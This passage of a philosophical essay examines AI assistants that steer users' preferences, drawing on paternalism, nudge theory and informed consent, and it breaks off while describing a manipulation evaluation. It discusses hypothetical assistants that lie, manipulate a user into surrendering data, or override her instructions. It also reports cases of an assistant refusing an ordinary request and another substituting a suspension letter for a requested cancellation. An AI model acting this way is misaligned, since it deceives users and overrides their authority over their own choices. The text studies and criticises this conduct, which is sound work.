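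Another possibility, proposed by Pettigrew, is that people facing choices that will change them should use a weighted average of what their different selves value. For Maya over thirty days, pressing first is worth −33 to her guarded self and 145 to her relaxed self, while plain service is worth 60 to both. Pressing has the higher average if her guarded self gets less than about 48% of the weight. Somebody therefore has to choose the weights before the average can settle the question, and a company that wants her data has an interest in that choice. Averaging also assumes that the two selves' numbers are on the same scale.

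Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best policy will work when preferences can change. They see a trade-off between helping only where all of a user's selves, present and future, would agree, at the risk of doing very little, and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. But they point out that people help one another acceptably all the time without a theory of what is best. A teacher can lend a pupil a difficult book without knowing which of the pupil's future selves has authority. AI assistants might reach acceptable compromises too.

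The comparison is reasonable up to a point. Teachers work within customs that people have argued over for centuries, and a pupil's parents can see which book she brought home. An assistant has few such customs, so its developers have to supply some of the judgement. In Maya's numbers, the rules that favour pressing her on the first day are the ones that count the approval of relaxed Maya, who exists only because the assistant pressed her. Developers can reject clear cases like this by refusing to count approval that their own system produced, even if they don't know which Maya is the true one.

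They can also recognise clear cases where changing a user's preferences is acceptable. If Maya asks for help in worrying less, and both then and afterwards values that help more than plain service, even the strictest version of the last rule allows it. The cases in between remain difficult. An assistant that nudges Diana off the couch when she is tired may please her later self, but it acts against her present wishes, and her present self is the only one it can ask.

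## When an assistant overrides or steers a user for her own good

Suppose now that the assistant does aim at Maya's good. Its developers measure her sleep accurately, and nobody profits from her data. With her permission, it learns that she sleeps badly mainly because she writes to friends until one in the morning. It tells her so, and she carries on. The assistant could then do several things she hasn't agreed to. It could lock her messaging app at midnight, or falsely claim that the app is down. It could switch on "do not disturb" every night and leave her to switch it off. Or it could spend a month making late-night messages seem slightly pathetic, until she no longer wants to send them. Any of these might help her sleep.

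### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by failing to do it, if:

- this interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
- he does it without her consent; and
- he does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or in some way promote her good.

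The lock and the lie meet all three conditions. So does the month of hints, if we count it as interfering with Maya's autonomy. The second condition can hold even if she doesn't object, because she may not know what is happening. The "do not disturb" setting is a less clear case, since she can switch it off with a tap. Dworkin also asks whether the word "only" is too strong. On a strict reading, a company that locks the app partly because rested customers renew their subscriptions isn't acting paternalistically, even though Maya loses just as much.

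A soft paternalist would interfere only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. Dworkin adapts John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, we may hold him back until we know whether he understands the danger, but we must let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks we may sometimes stop him even then. Maya knows what late nights do to her, so soft paternalism seems to rule out the lock. A defender of the lock could reply that by one in the morning she is too tired to decide properly. But that would let the assistant overrule her almost every night she ignores its advice, so the assistant would need better evidence than her tiredness.

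Paternalists also disagree about whether they may correct only a person's means or her ends as well. Someone who values safety above convenience but doesn't wear a seat belt has chosen a poor means to her own end. A motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to a longer life has a different end, and only a paternalist about ends would make him wear a helmet. Which kind of paternalism the lock is depends on what Maya cares about. She may want to sleep but keep losing track of time, or she may prefer being tired to leaving a friend alone during a divorce.

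In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether the person is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook or by one wholly outside it. He counts her "true" or "ideal" self as part of her own outlook. That makes the internal standard easy to stretch, because an assistant could overrule everything Maya says and still claim to be following her ideal self.

Finally, the lock only takes away an option, while the hints change what she wants and leave all her options open. Much of the older debate concerned laws, which mostly work like the lock, but an assistant can work in either way.

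### The case for stepping in

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that we may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* finds two arguments behind this principle. The utilitarian one is that interference tends to do more harm than good. This supports only a presumption against interfering, and an assistant with a year of Maya's data might be an exception. Hausman (2018) similarly says that a wise, well-informed big brother or sister who sought his good could make better decisions for him than he makes himself.

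Mill also argued that a person's way of living is best because it is her own, and better data doesn't refute that. But even this argument permits some interference, because people can use their freedom to destroy it. Mill would not let anyone contract into slavery, for example. He also excluded children from his principle. Neither exception does much to justify overriding Maya, who is an adult and will still be free tomorrow.

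The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed soft paternalism into a more general position. When someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, we may give her information or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but if she then makes a voluntary choice, we must respect it. We might all agree to this in advance, knowing that we are sometimes confused or depressed. The assistant could therefore remind Maya at midnight that she has an early train, but it could not take her phone away once she had answered.

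Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards their own good without removing options. They point out that every choice has to be presented in some way. Maya's phone has to either make a noise at midnight or stay silent, so somebody has to pick a setting. They propose picking the one that makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

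Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) gives examples where steering people for their own good seems easy to justify. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Edna has long meant to join her university's pension plan, and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Sunstein compares such nudges to satellite navigation, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. He accepts that this is paternalism, though only about means. Dworkin doubts that most nudges are paternalistic, because a warning label, for example, doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. He suggests that "benevolence" would describe them just as well.

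Sunstein adds cases of weak self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit and does so because of the pictures on the packet. He asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said yes. He calls this a preliminary test, and he introduced the question by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which encourages agreement. A person can also admit to overeating without wanting her assistant to intervene.

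### The insult

A person may have reason to resent an intervention even if it works. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism is objectionable because one person, believing his judgement is better, substitutes it for another's on a matter that is properly hers to control. Jonathan Quong's 2011 account also centres on a negative judgement about the other person's ability to run her own life. Acting on such a judgement treats an adult as less than an equal. This explains why Maya could sleep well for a month and still be angry when she learned that the app had never been down, and how a nudge can insult someone without taking anything from her.

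Both accounts require somebody to make the judgement, and an assistant might not make any judgements. But its developers make one if they decide that users can't be trusted to decide when to go to bed and train the assistant accordingly.

One reply is that the negative judgement is often true and we don't always mind it. A man who hands his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking has made the judgement about himself. Shiffrin and Quong can accept this example, because he chose the arrangement. If the friend takes the keys without asking, the danger to the man and to other people may outweigh the insult. That defence is weaker in Maya's case, because she risks only a bad day on Tuesday.

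### Knowing what someone really wants

The economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves". Sometimes they mean what people actually say about their own lapses, as when dinner guests thank their host for taking away a bowl of nuts they couldn't stop eating. Elsewhere they mean what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Few nudges are backed by a real judgement like the guests' thanks. The second interpretation can justify far more nudges, but it relies on a choice nobody has made. A woman who eats cake every day may be failing to resist it, or she may enjoy cake and not care about living to ninety. The two look the same from outside, as they do with Maya at one in the morning.

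Thaler and Sunstein's "purified" preferences are those a person would have if she made no errors. Hausman (2022) objects in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that behavioural economists have found no stable ranking of options in people's heads, so there may be nothing to purify.

Sunstein replies that people like Luke have clear goals, and that in less clear cases designers can look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of users leave "do not disturb" on when it is on by default, and 20% switch it on when it is off by default. If nobody chooses a setting just to defy the default, 20% want it on either way, 30% want it off either way, and the other 50% follow the default. Most people with a firm preference want it off, but those who follow the default may be different, perhaps because they are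 more tired. In *Which Way to Nudge?*, Goldin (2016) describes two ways to uncover the preferences of people swayed by a nudge, and thinks they hold promise in many areas of policy.

People who design pension schemes or cafeterias need such methods because they can't consult each person at the moment of choice. Maya's assistant is already talking to her, so when it can ask what she wants, it has much less excuse for acting on a guess.

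### Control over one's own evaluations

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised another objection in 2010, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes at length. They distinguish freedom, which depends on the alternatives a person has, from autonomy, the extent of her control over her own evaluations and deliberation. Suppose subliminal messages worked, and a government used television to flash "Brush your teeth!" at its citizens. Hausman and Welch think this could threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than a fine for driving without a seat belt. A driver who puts on the belt to avoid the fine has still made a choice, whereas the person brushing his teeth has lost some control over what he values.

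If they are right, the gentlest method is not necessarily the least intrusive. Maya knows that the lock on her app takes away an option, and she can complain about it. The month of hints is harder for her to object to, because it takes away nothing she could point to.

Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that people who are nudged keep their agency because they keep their freedom of choice, and that they always choose within some arrangement of options. His point about freedom of choice doesn't answer Hausman and Welch, who never claimed that nudges remove options. They largely accept his point about arrangements, saying that if some influence is unavoidable, it must be permissible. They also accept cooling-off periods and requiring people to choose, since these counteract mistakes without pushing anyone towards a particular answer. But when someone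 shapes a choice deliberately, Hausman and Welch still see one person imposing his will on another, even if chance would have distorted the choice just as much.

Openness reduces this worry. A default can serve as advice if people know who set it and why. A study of end-of-life care decisions, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that a default had as much effect when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness as when they didn't. Under a limited test in the same encyclopedia, a nudge restricts autonomy if the person would reject the influence once she knew about it and the nudge would then stop working. "Do not disturb" could easily pass this test, but the hints would probably fail because they depend on Maya not noticing what they are for.

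### When the steering changes the judge

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains a further problem, which the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself identified in 2019. Thaler and Sunstein's test asks people after the nudge whether it left them better off. Suppose a government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the government pushed him towards an end he didn't have, and he approves only because the nudge succeeded. Making his judgement better informed doesn't help, because he would still approve if he knew all the facts.

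In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul describes experiences that teach us something we couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what we care about. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All her friends and relations have already converted, and they tell her it is wonderful. They are sincere, but the change has already altered them.

An obvious repair is to ask people beforehand as well. Pettigrew argues that this isn't enough if we consult only what they value at each moment. He imagines someone who slightly prefers parenthood before adopting and still prefers it afterwards, but who becomes so unhappy as a parent that both kinds of life seem poor to him. He would endorse the nudge both times, and it would still be a bad one. Pettigrew therefore applies his weighted average of earlier and later selves, with weights that the person sets within moral limits.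 His two examples give the present self three quarters of the weight:

| Case | Values before (childless / parent) | Values after adopting (childless / parent) | Weighted value of each life (childless / parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 / 8 | 4 / 128 | 12 / 38 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 / 128 | 8 / 12 | 120 / 99 |

If he stays childless his values don't change, so the weighted value of that life is the value he gave it before. The method correctly forbids nudging the unhappy parent, but Pettigrew accepts that it permits nudging the happy one, the case that seemed so objectionable at first. The happy parent values parenthood at 128, so the method permits the nudge if his later self gets only slightly more than a thirtieth of the weight. An assistant that changes a user thoroughly enough could therefore justify the change with very little weight on her later self. Letting her set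 the weights in advance gives some protection, but Pettigrew admits that many people have never set any.

Sunstein acknowledges the difficulty. In his example, Mary likes the cheap health plan her employer enrols her in, but she would also have liked an expensive one, so her own judgement can't decide between them. He maintains that the test still rules out nudges people end up disliking, but he also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the criterion is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy either way. They suggest that assessing welfare directly may settle some cases. That is a considerable retreat, because someone other than the chooser then has to say what counts as a good life.

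### Alice asks for fast food

The nudges discussed so far lacked the person's prior agreement, but sometimes she asks for the interference herself. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for junk food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food.

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which someone binds her later self. It is named after Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. For example, a person with bipolar disorder may ask her doctors to treat her in a future manic episode even if she refuses at the time. If such an agreement is valid, overriding her later refusal isn't straightforwardly paternalistic, because she consented to it. But if she can withdraw that consent at any time, her later refusal withdraws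 it. Calling the arrangement a contract doesn't settle which of her two instructions has authority.

The case for ignoring Ulysses is strong because he predicted this change of mind. The song will impair his judgement for an hour, giving in would kill him, and he will be glad of the ropes again once the ship has passed. The case for overriding Alice is weaker in each respect. A craving impairs her judgement less than the song impairs his, one burger does little harm, and she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Perhaps her doctor has relaxed the diet, or nothing else is open and she hasn't eaten since breakfast.

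The earlier self isn't always wiser, as reward lock-in shows. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot trained on what its user wants at the start may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he was bound to question later. On Pettigrew's view, Alice may owe her past self some weight because she now benefits from that self's weeks of dieting. That gives Alice a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't by itself authorise the assistant to decide for her.

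Refusing her would be justified if she gave the instruction calmly and knowingly, the instruction clearly covered a request like this one, and the request comes from the weakness she described rather than from something she has learned since. The assistant must also not have helped cause that weakness. In the other version of Carroll and colleagues' story, it soothes her worries because that raises her satisfaction, so it can't treat her new request as an independent change of mind. She also needs a way to end the arrangement. The assistant's refusal delays her by a minute if she can open a delivery app herself, but it could leave her without dinner if the assistant controls her payments.

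A delay may serve her better than always refusing or always complying. Suppose she asks for fast food ten times, seven from a craving she wanted to resist and three for a good reason. An assistant that always refuses fails her three times, and one that always complies fails her seven times. If five of the cravings pass within twenty minutes, an assistant that waits that long and then does whatever she still wants fails her only twice. The wait inconveniences her when her reason is good, but the assistant no longer has to judge her reasons. She could choose the length of the delay when she first gives the instruction, and require the same delay before she can cancel the instruction.

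### What an assistant adds to older paternalism

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for nudges that work through continuous analysis of data. Seat belt laws and speed bumps treat all drivers alike, regardless of what each finds hard to resist, whereas a hypernudge changes as the system observes how a person responds. It also sends data about her to its designers and adjusts to patterns across the whole population.

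An assistant that learns which nudges work on a particular user undermines one of the main defences of nudging, that people can easily resist it. Each midnight reminder to Maya may be easy to dismiss, but if the assistant tries different wordings and times and keeps those she dismisses least often, it is searching for a reminder that she in particular won't resist. She can still dismiss every reminder, but she becomes less likely to do so.

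Assistants can also go beyond what users ask for. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system called Dawn that records what people do on their computers, infers their motives and proposes actions to meet their underlying needs. For example, if a student wants to learn but gets ChatGPT to do her homework, Dawn might protect time for study in her calendar. Twelve people let it observe them for at least four days. In 140 ratings of 35 tasks, they judged that actions based on these inferences met their needs significantly better and were just as useful in the short term.

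Dawn proposed actions for people to rate, which is some protection against paternalism, but its inferences still carry the risk Sugden describes. In one of the researchers' examples, the system could infer that someone who juggles administrative tasks is overcommitted or that she is putting off more important work, depending on which other observations it combines with this one. Participants rated Dawn's inferences as deeper than those of an earlier method (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3). Their average accuracy rating was lower (1.30 against 1.72), although the researchers don't regard this as a sacrifice of accuracy. A deep but mistaken account of someone's motives could do more damage than a shallow one, since it gives the assistant more confidence to act against what she says.

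An assistant's mistakes can also affect far more people than a doctor's. A doctor who misjudges what 5% of her 2,000 patients want lets down 100 people, who can find a doctor with other views. If 100 million people use one assistant, the same error rate affects five million of them, all in the same way. Even a policy that is right about sleep could make people's lives more alike, which Mill would have considered a loss.

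An assistant's stated concern for the user doesn't prove much either, since Williams and colleagues' models also justified harmful advice as good for her.

### The opposite fault

Training an assistant to do whatever users ask would avoid paternalism but can still fail those users. This happened when OpenAI's 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter them, and when Claude wrote personal messages that people sent and then regretted. Zhao and colleagues complain that current systems tend to repeat or speed up what users already do, even when it works against what they need. The student gets her finished homework each week and learns nothing. An assistant that never mentions this respects her instructions but ignores something she has said she wants.

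Companies have begun to address both paternalism and neglect of users' wellbeing in their guidance for AI models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Anthropic generally favours a user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only her. Claude must still judge how much to say and how often.

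Under Feinberg's position, the assistant may disagree with the user as long as it then accepts her decision. It can tell the student that she is learning little from its essays and offer to explain the problem instead. If she says that she has three deadlines and doesn't care about this course, it should take her word for it. The assistant can give Maya her midnight reminder, but if she answers that her friend needs her tonight, it should let her write.

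## When a user's consent settles the matter

An assistant that locks Maya's messaging app at midnight is being paternalistic if she hasn't agreed to it, but is doing her a favour if she asked for the lock. Because consent can make this much difference, a company accused of changing its users will reply that they agreed. Whether that is a good reply depends on what they agreed to and how they came to agree.

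### What valid consent requires

Most of the theory comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a doctor or researcher normally needs informed consent for any substantial intervention in an adult's body or private sphere. The usual conditions are these:

- Capacity: the person is able to understand the decision and weigh it up at the time.
- Information: the other side has told her what she needs to know.
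- Understanding: she has grasped what she was told.
- Voluntariness: nobody has coerced her, for example by threatening to make her seriously worse off unless she agrees.
- The power to withdraw: she can change her mind later, and the other side must then stop.

Courts have used three standards for how much information is enough for consent: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, or what this person would want to know, given her values. Maya worries more than most people about her friends' secrets, and only the third standard guarantees that the assistant will mention them before it asks for her messages.

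Philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires understanding. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, observe that participants in medical research often understand the risks poorly, so on the standard view they haven't validly consented. Some philosophers reply that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. That may excuse a researcher who has explained everything clearly, but an assistant can easily ask Maya what she thinks will happen to her messages, and explain again if she is wrong.

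Whether people can withdraw consent depends on what they consented to. A patient can call off an operation she agreed to, but someone who has sold her car can't demand it back. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity. Sun adds that different norms probably apply to property. Personal data don't fit either case neatly, because Maya can cut off the assistant's access to her messages but can't undo what it has already inferred from them.

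In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) distinguish two senses of the term. The first is an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her. The second is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a form. In a 1982 survey of American doctors, only 26% said that informed consent had anything to do with a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. A tap on "allow" is consent in the institutional sense, but whether it is also an autonomous authorisation depends on how the user came to give it.

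| Version | Condition in doubt | What would make a later yes valid |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains benefits and risks, asks once | None, if she understands | Nothing more |
| B: mentions only the benefits | Information | Tell her the risks and ask again |
| C: offers confidences so that she feels indebted | Information and voluntariness | Admit that the confidences were false, and ask again without them |
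| D: asks until she gives in | Voluntariness | Switch sharing off and wait for her to raise it |
| E: makes her care less over several weeks | Voluntariness, and information if it includes how she came to agree | Tell her what the assistant did, and ask after a period without its influence |
| F: does the same at her request | None for the change itself, if she understood her request | Ask separately about the data |

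Version E is the hardest to assess. When Maya offers her data, she has the capacity to consent, knows the risks and faces no threat. But she doesn't know that the assistant spent weeks making her more willing to offer it, and a reasonable person would probably want to know that. Maya also can't consent on behalf of the friend who wrote to her about a divorce, so even in version A her consent doesn't settle that friend's claim.

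### When the assistant produced the yes

The company can't defend version E by pointing out that Maya offered the data herself, because her permission for the data, even if valid, wouldn't extend to how the assistant obtained it. People consent to an act under some description. Maya agreed that the assistant could read her calendar, location and messages, but no one asked her about the jokes.

The defence is also circular. Her permission justifies taking the data only if it is valid, and on Beauchamp and Faden's account, permission is valid only if it wasn't controlled by influences that "engineer the outcome". The company has to show that the jokes weren't such an influence before it can rely on her permission, so it can't use her permission to show that the jokes were acceptable.

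Consent can count even when the assistant helped to bring it about. In version A, Maya agrees because of what the assistant tells her. Patients likewise agree to operations because doctors have explained them, and Beauchamp and Faden even list a recommendation among the components of informed consent. The circularity argument shows only that the company must defend its method without relying on the consent that the method produced.

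The assistant in A can do so. Without its explanation, Maya would have known less about what she was agreeing to. The jokes in E made her more likely to agree without making her better informed or freer. We can therefore ask whether an influence improves the conditions for a good decision or only makes the user more likely to agree.

A friendly tone may calm an anxious person enough to think, but also make it harder for her to refuse. A doctor may put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question how far such mild manipulation invalidates consent. The circularity argument can't settle these cases, so we have to go back to the tests for manipulation.

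Other companies may also want to rely on Maya's new attitude. Suppose an unrelated app, which did nothing to wear her down, honestly asks her for the same data a week after version E ends. Most people think a surgeon must not remove a kidney from a patient whose family has coerced her into donating, even if the surgeon put no pressure on her. An app that knows what the assistant did is in a similar position, although the pressure on Maya was much milder.

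Unlike consent, a refusal can still bind others when it rests on a misunderstanding. A patient who turns down surgery because he has misunderstood the facts hasn't made an informed decision, but his doctors still may not force him to have it. If an assistant had frightened Maya into refusing, somebody could correct the false impression and ask her again, but nobody could take her data on the grounds that her refusal was flawed.

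### Approval after the fact

A company could also appeal to consent that users give afterwards. Gerald Dworkin defended some parental interference on the grounds that the child will come to welcome it. Rosemary Carter developed the idea of subsequent consent in 1977, and most philosophers have since rejected it. Eric Chwang defends it by arguing that the objections apply either to both prior and subsequent consent or to neither.

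He is right that permission beforehand and approval afterward share some faults. People can misunderstand what they are agreeing to, or give in to pressure, in either case. But the act itself can cause only the later approval. In version F, Maya asked for help before the assistant started joking about privacy, so the jokes can't explain her request. In version E, they may explain all of her later contentment. Asking first is less of an advantage with an assistant she has used for years, because its earlier influence may be part of why she asked.

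Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which sincere approval of a decision doesn't justify it. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no risk. Once she has a child, she will love that child and wouldn't exchange it for the one she might have had by waiting. She will be glad whichever she chooses, but this is no reason to conceive now, because her gladness would come from an attachment that the decision itself created.

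The same question arises in psychedelic therapy, which uses drugs such as psilocybin to treat depression and other conditions. UCSF's *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy* mentions clinicians' anecdotal reports that patients whose basic beliefs changed liked their new ones, and asks how the patients' earlier selves would have seen the change.

Pettigrew's distinction between being glad of a choice and being glad that somebody steered you to it helps a little. Maya might be pleased to worry less about privacy but annoyed that the assistant used jokes to change her mind, and only her annoyance would bear on whether it treated her properly. But six weeks of jokes may also have changed how she feels about being persuaded by jokes.

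For the same reason, disapproval afterwards is better evidence than approval. Everything the assistant did in version E pushed Maya towards being content, so if she objects anyway, her objection probably has little to do with its influence. Approval still has some value, because once she knows the whole story, she can forgive the assistant and let it keep using her data. But this doesn't mean it had her permission in the third week.

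### Agreeing to be changed

In version F, Maya consents to a change in her attitudes, as people do when they hire a coach or go to a therapist. It may seem that people can't give informed consent to such a change, because they can't know what their lives will be like once they value different things.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, answers this objection for psychedelic therapy. Patients can't imagine the experience beforehand, and it may alter their values. But they often know that they want to leave their present state and that the treatment is an effective way to do so, and he thinks this can be enough for consent. Maya knows what it is like to lie awake worrying about who can see her photographs, and she wants that to stop. This supports her consent to worrying less, but not to complete indifference, which she may never have considered.

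The speed of the change also matters. Villiger points out that change in ordinary psychotherapy usually takes months or years, so patients can reconsider after each stage and stop. He contrasts this with a single psychedelic session, whose effects are hard to reverse. BMJ's *The trip is not the transformation* (2026) disputes that contrast, arguing that lasting change depends on the daily decisions people make after the session. If so, psychedelic patients also have many chances to turn back. But gradual change protects only people who know it is happening, and Maya never notices Version E because it is gradual.

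Consent to being changed should be fairly specific. Bioethicists usually object to blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best, although no consent can cover every detail. If Maya says "Help me worry less about privacy", she might want to stop checking her settings every night without wanting to share her friends' messages. So before it starts, the assistant should ask how much she wants to change, for how long, and what she wants to leave as it is.

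The assistant should also tell Maya that it stands to gain. A therapist who has treated a patient's anxiety about money shouldn't then ask her for a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent needs to be more robust when a practitioner has conflicting interests and nobody is supervising him, and an assistant seeking Maya's data may meet both conditions. Her request in version F justifies the change in her attitude, provided the assistant does only what she asked, but it needs separate permission for her data.

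Methods Maya can't see are harder to justify, but humour may work less well if the assistant says each joke is part of the treatment. Patients can ask doctors to withhold details unless they later ask for them. Similarly, Maya could agree to let the assistant use humour and encouragement without pointing it out each time, as long as she can read a full record whenever she likes. She would then have authorised the kind of method, even if she didn't notice every use. This wouldn't allow the assistant to lie about the risks. Prominent bioethicists condemn deceptive placebos even when they make patients feel better, and a lie about privacy would also undermine any later decision about her data.

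Stopping is the hardest part, because successful treatment also removes Maya's wish to withdraw. Weekly reviews may not help if each one compares her only with the week before. Suppose her concern for privacy falls by 5 points a week on a scale of 100, and she would object to any weekly fall of more than 10. She would approve the change at every review for ten weeks and lose 50 points. If she had said at the start that the assistant must stop once she had lost 20, it would stop after four weeks. She could then spend time away from its influence before deciding whether to continue. Like Alice's instruction about junk food, this limit binds her later self, but it is easier to defend because it only makes the assistant pause.

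### Learning which changes a user wants

Few users will write such limits for themselves. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that systems should learn how users feel about their own preferences. They argue that methods that only penalise preference shifts, or remove the incentive to cause them, can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Some users are glad that a system's recommendations have changed their tastes.

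People can have such feelings about tastes they have or tastes they lack. Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. One of the two researchers, for example, doesn't like mushrooms but wishes they did.

They suggest two ways of finding out. A system that could predict how a recommendation would change a user could first ask her whether she was comfortable with that, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. It could also tell her what it thinks it has learned about her, with examples, and let her correct it. If it has concluded from her viewing that she loves 1970s musicals, she can reply that they aren't really her taste, and the system can treat that viewing as an anomaly. Maya's assistant could tell her that she has twice allowed location sharing after a late night, and ask whether she wants to keep doing so.

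The first method depends on predictions that may not exist, since nobody has yet measured how an assistant changes lasting preferences over weeks. The second is more practical, but its questions need careful wording, because asking "You seem more relaxed about sharing lately. Shall I remember that?" could itself make her more relaxed about sharing.

An assistant that learns a user's meta-preferences must also decide how much weight to give them. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Maya may vaguely wish she were a more private person and still badly want help with tonight's travel plans.

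A more serious objection is that an assistant can shape meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change their other preferences with their approval. How easily it could do this is unknown.

In the numerical version of Maya's case, plain service earns 2 points a day and data-based service earns 5 once she is relaxed. Suppose the assistant may make her relaxed only if she welcomes the change. It can bring her to welcome it by spending five days on flattery and jokes, which earn nothing, and she then relaxes without any pressing. Over H days the assistant earns 5(H − 5), which exceeds the 2H from plain service from the ninth day on. Without the requirement, pressing her first earned more than plain service from the fourth day on. Checking her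 meta-preferences therefore delays the incentive to change her but does not remove it.

Asking what she thinks of her meta-preferences would leave the same gap one level up. It would help more to record her wishes before the assistant has had much influence on them, and to look into any later change before acting on it. But the record can't be permanent, because people also change their minds for good reasons about who they want to be.

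### Too many questions

Asking before every change would soon exhaust users. Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 concluded that existing consent mechanisms are poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, 2026). Most of these mechanisms treat consent as a single event in which one person permits one service to do one thing. An agent booking a restaurant may give the user's address to the first place it tries, fail to get a table and move on to another, leaving the first restaurant with her address. If she withdraws her consent halfway through a task, other agents working on it may carry on.

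Asking permission at every step doesn't solve the problem, as website cookie banners have shown. People got used to them and stopped making informed decisions. If Maya's assistant asked about 40 uses of her data a day, and each question took 15 seconds to read properly, she would spend ten minutes a day on them. She would probably start tapping "allow" without reading, even on the one question that mattered.

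Jenkins and colleagues discuss asking for consent less often but more seriously. Very sensitive decisions could require the user to prove her identity instead of just tapping yes, and programmers could block certain actions unless she authorises them. For the rest, an assistant could learn what she usually wants and ask only before doing something different. How different the action must be before the assistant asks remains an open question. After version E, an assistant that learned from Maya's recent behaviour would ask her less about privacy, because she had stopped objecting.

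### When the assistant answers for her

An assistant that decides when not to ask is already granting some permissions itself. One defence is that Maya would have agreed. The philosopher David Enoch considers a case like Mill's damaged bridge, where restraining someone who can't be warned in time may be permissible because he would have consented if he had known of the danger. Doctors reason similarly about unconscious patients in an emergency. In these cases there is no time to ask, or the person can't answer. But Maya's assistant can usually ask her, and it may predict her answer badly, as the language models in the *PrivacySim* study often did.

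Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studies assistants that let their accumulated picture of a user override her current instruction without her authorisation. In one public report, a user asked for one last image prompt. The user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, so the assistant refused and called the requests procrastination. Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people in which some assistants were told to cancel something but wrote a letter suspending it instead. Of the participants who received this letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked for.

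Most of those who sent the suspension letter may have decided that suspending was fine, so the 75% doesn't measure how many were misled. But the 11 show that someone can approve a document without authorising what it does. Maya could similarly approve "my usual privacy settings" without realising that the assistant has changed what it treats as usual. Beauchamp and Faden require a person to understand that she is authorising something, and Maya would not be authorising settings she didn't know had changed.

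Delegation can still be legitimate. Maya might tell her assistant to share her location with taxi companies during a journey and with nobody else. The assistant then follows a rule she set, and she can check whether it did. It can also refuse unfamiliar requests on her behalf fairly freely, since she can reverse a refusal later but can't take back data that has been shared. It shouldn't approve its own requests for her data, however well it predicts her answers, because it may have influenced those answers.

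## Safeguards in evaluation, product design and law

A rule that an assistant must never approve its own requests for data is useful only if somebody checks that the assistant follows it. Developers can test a model before release, designers can change what users see, and governments can punish companies afterwards. Most current methods would catch versions B and D of Maya's case more easily than version E, where no single conversation contains anything false or forceful.

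### Testing the words and testing the effect

An evaluation can look for manipulation in a model's text or in its effects on readers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies that measured both, testing the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of favouring one side. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other half.

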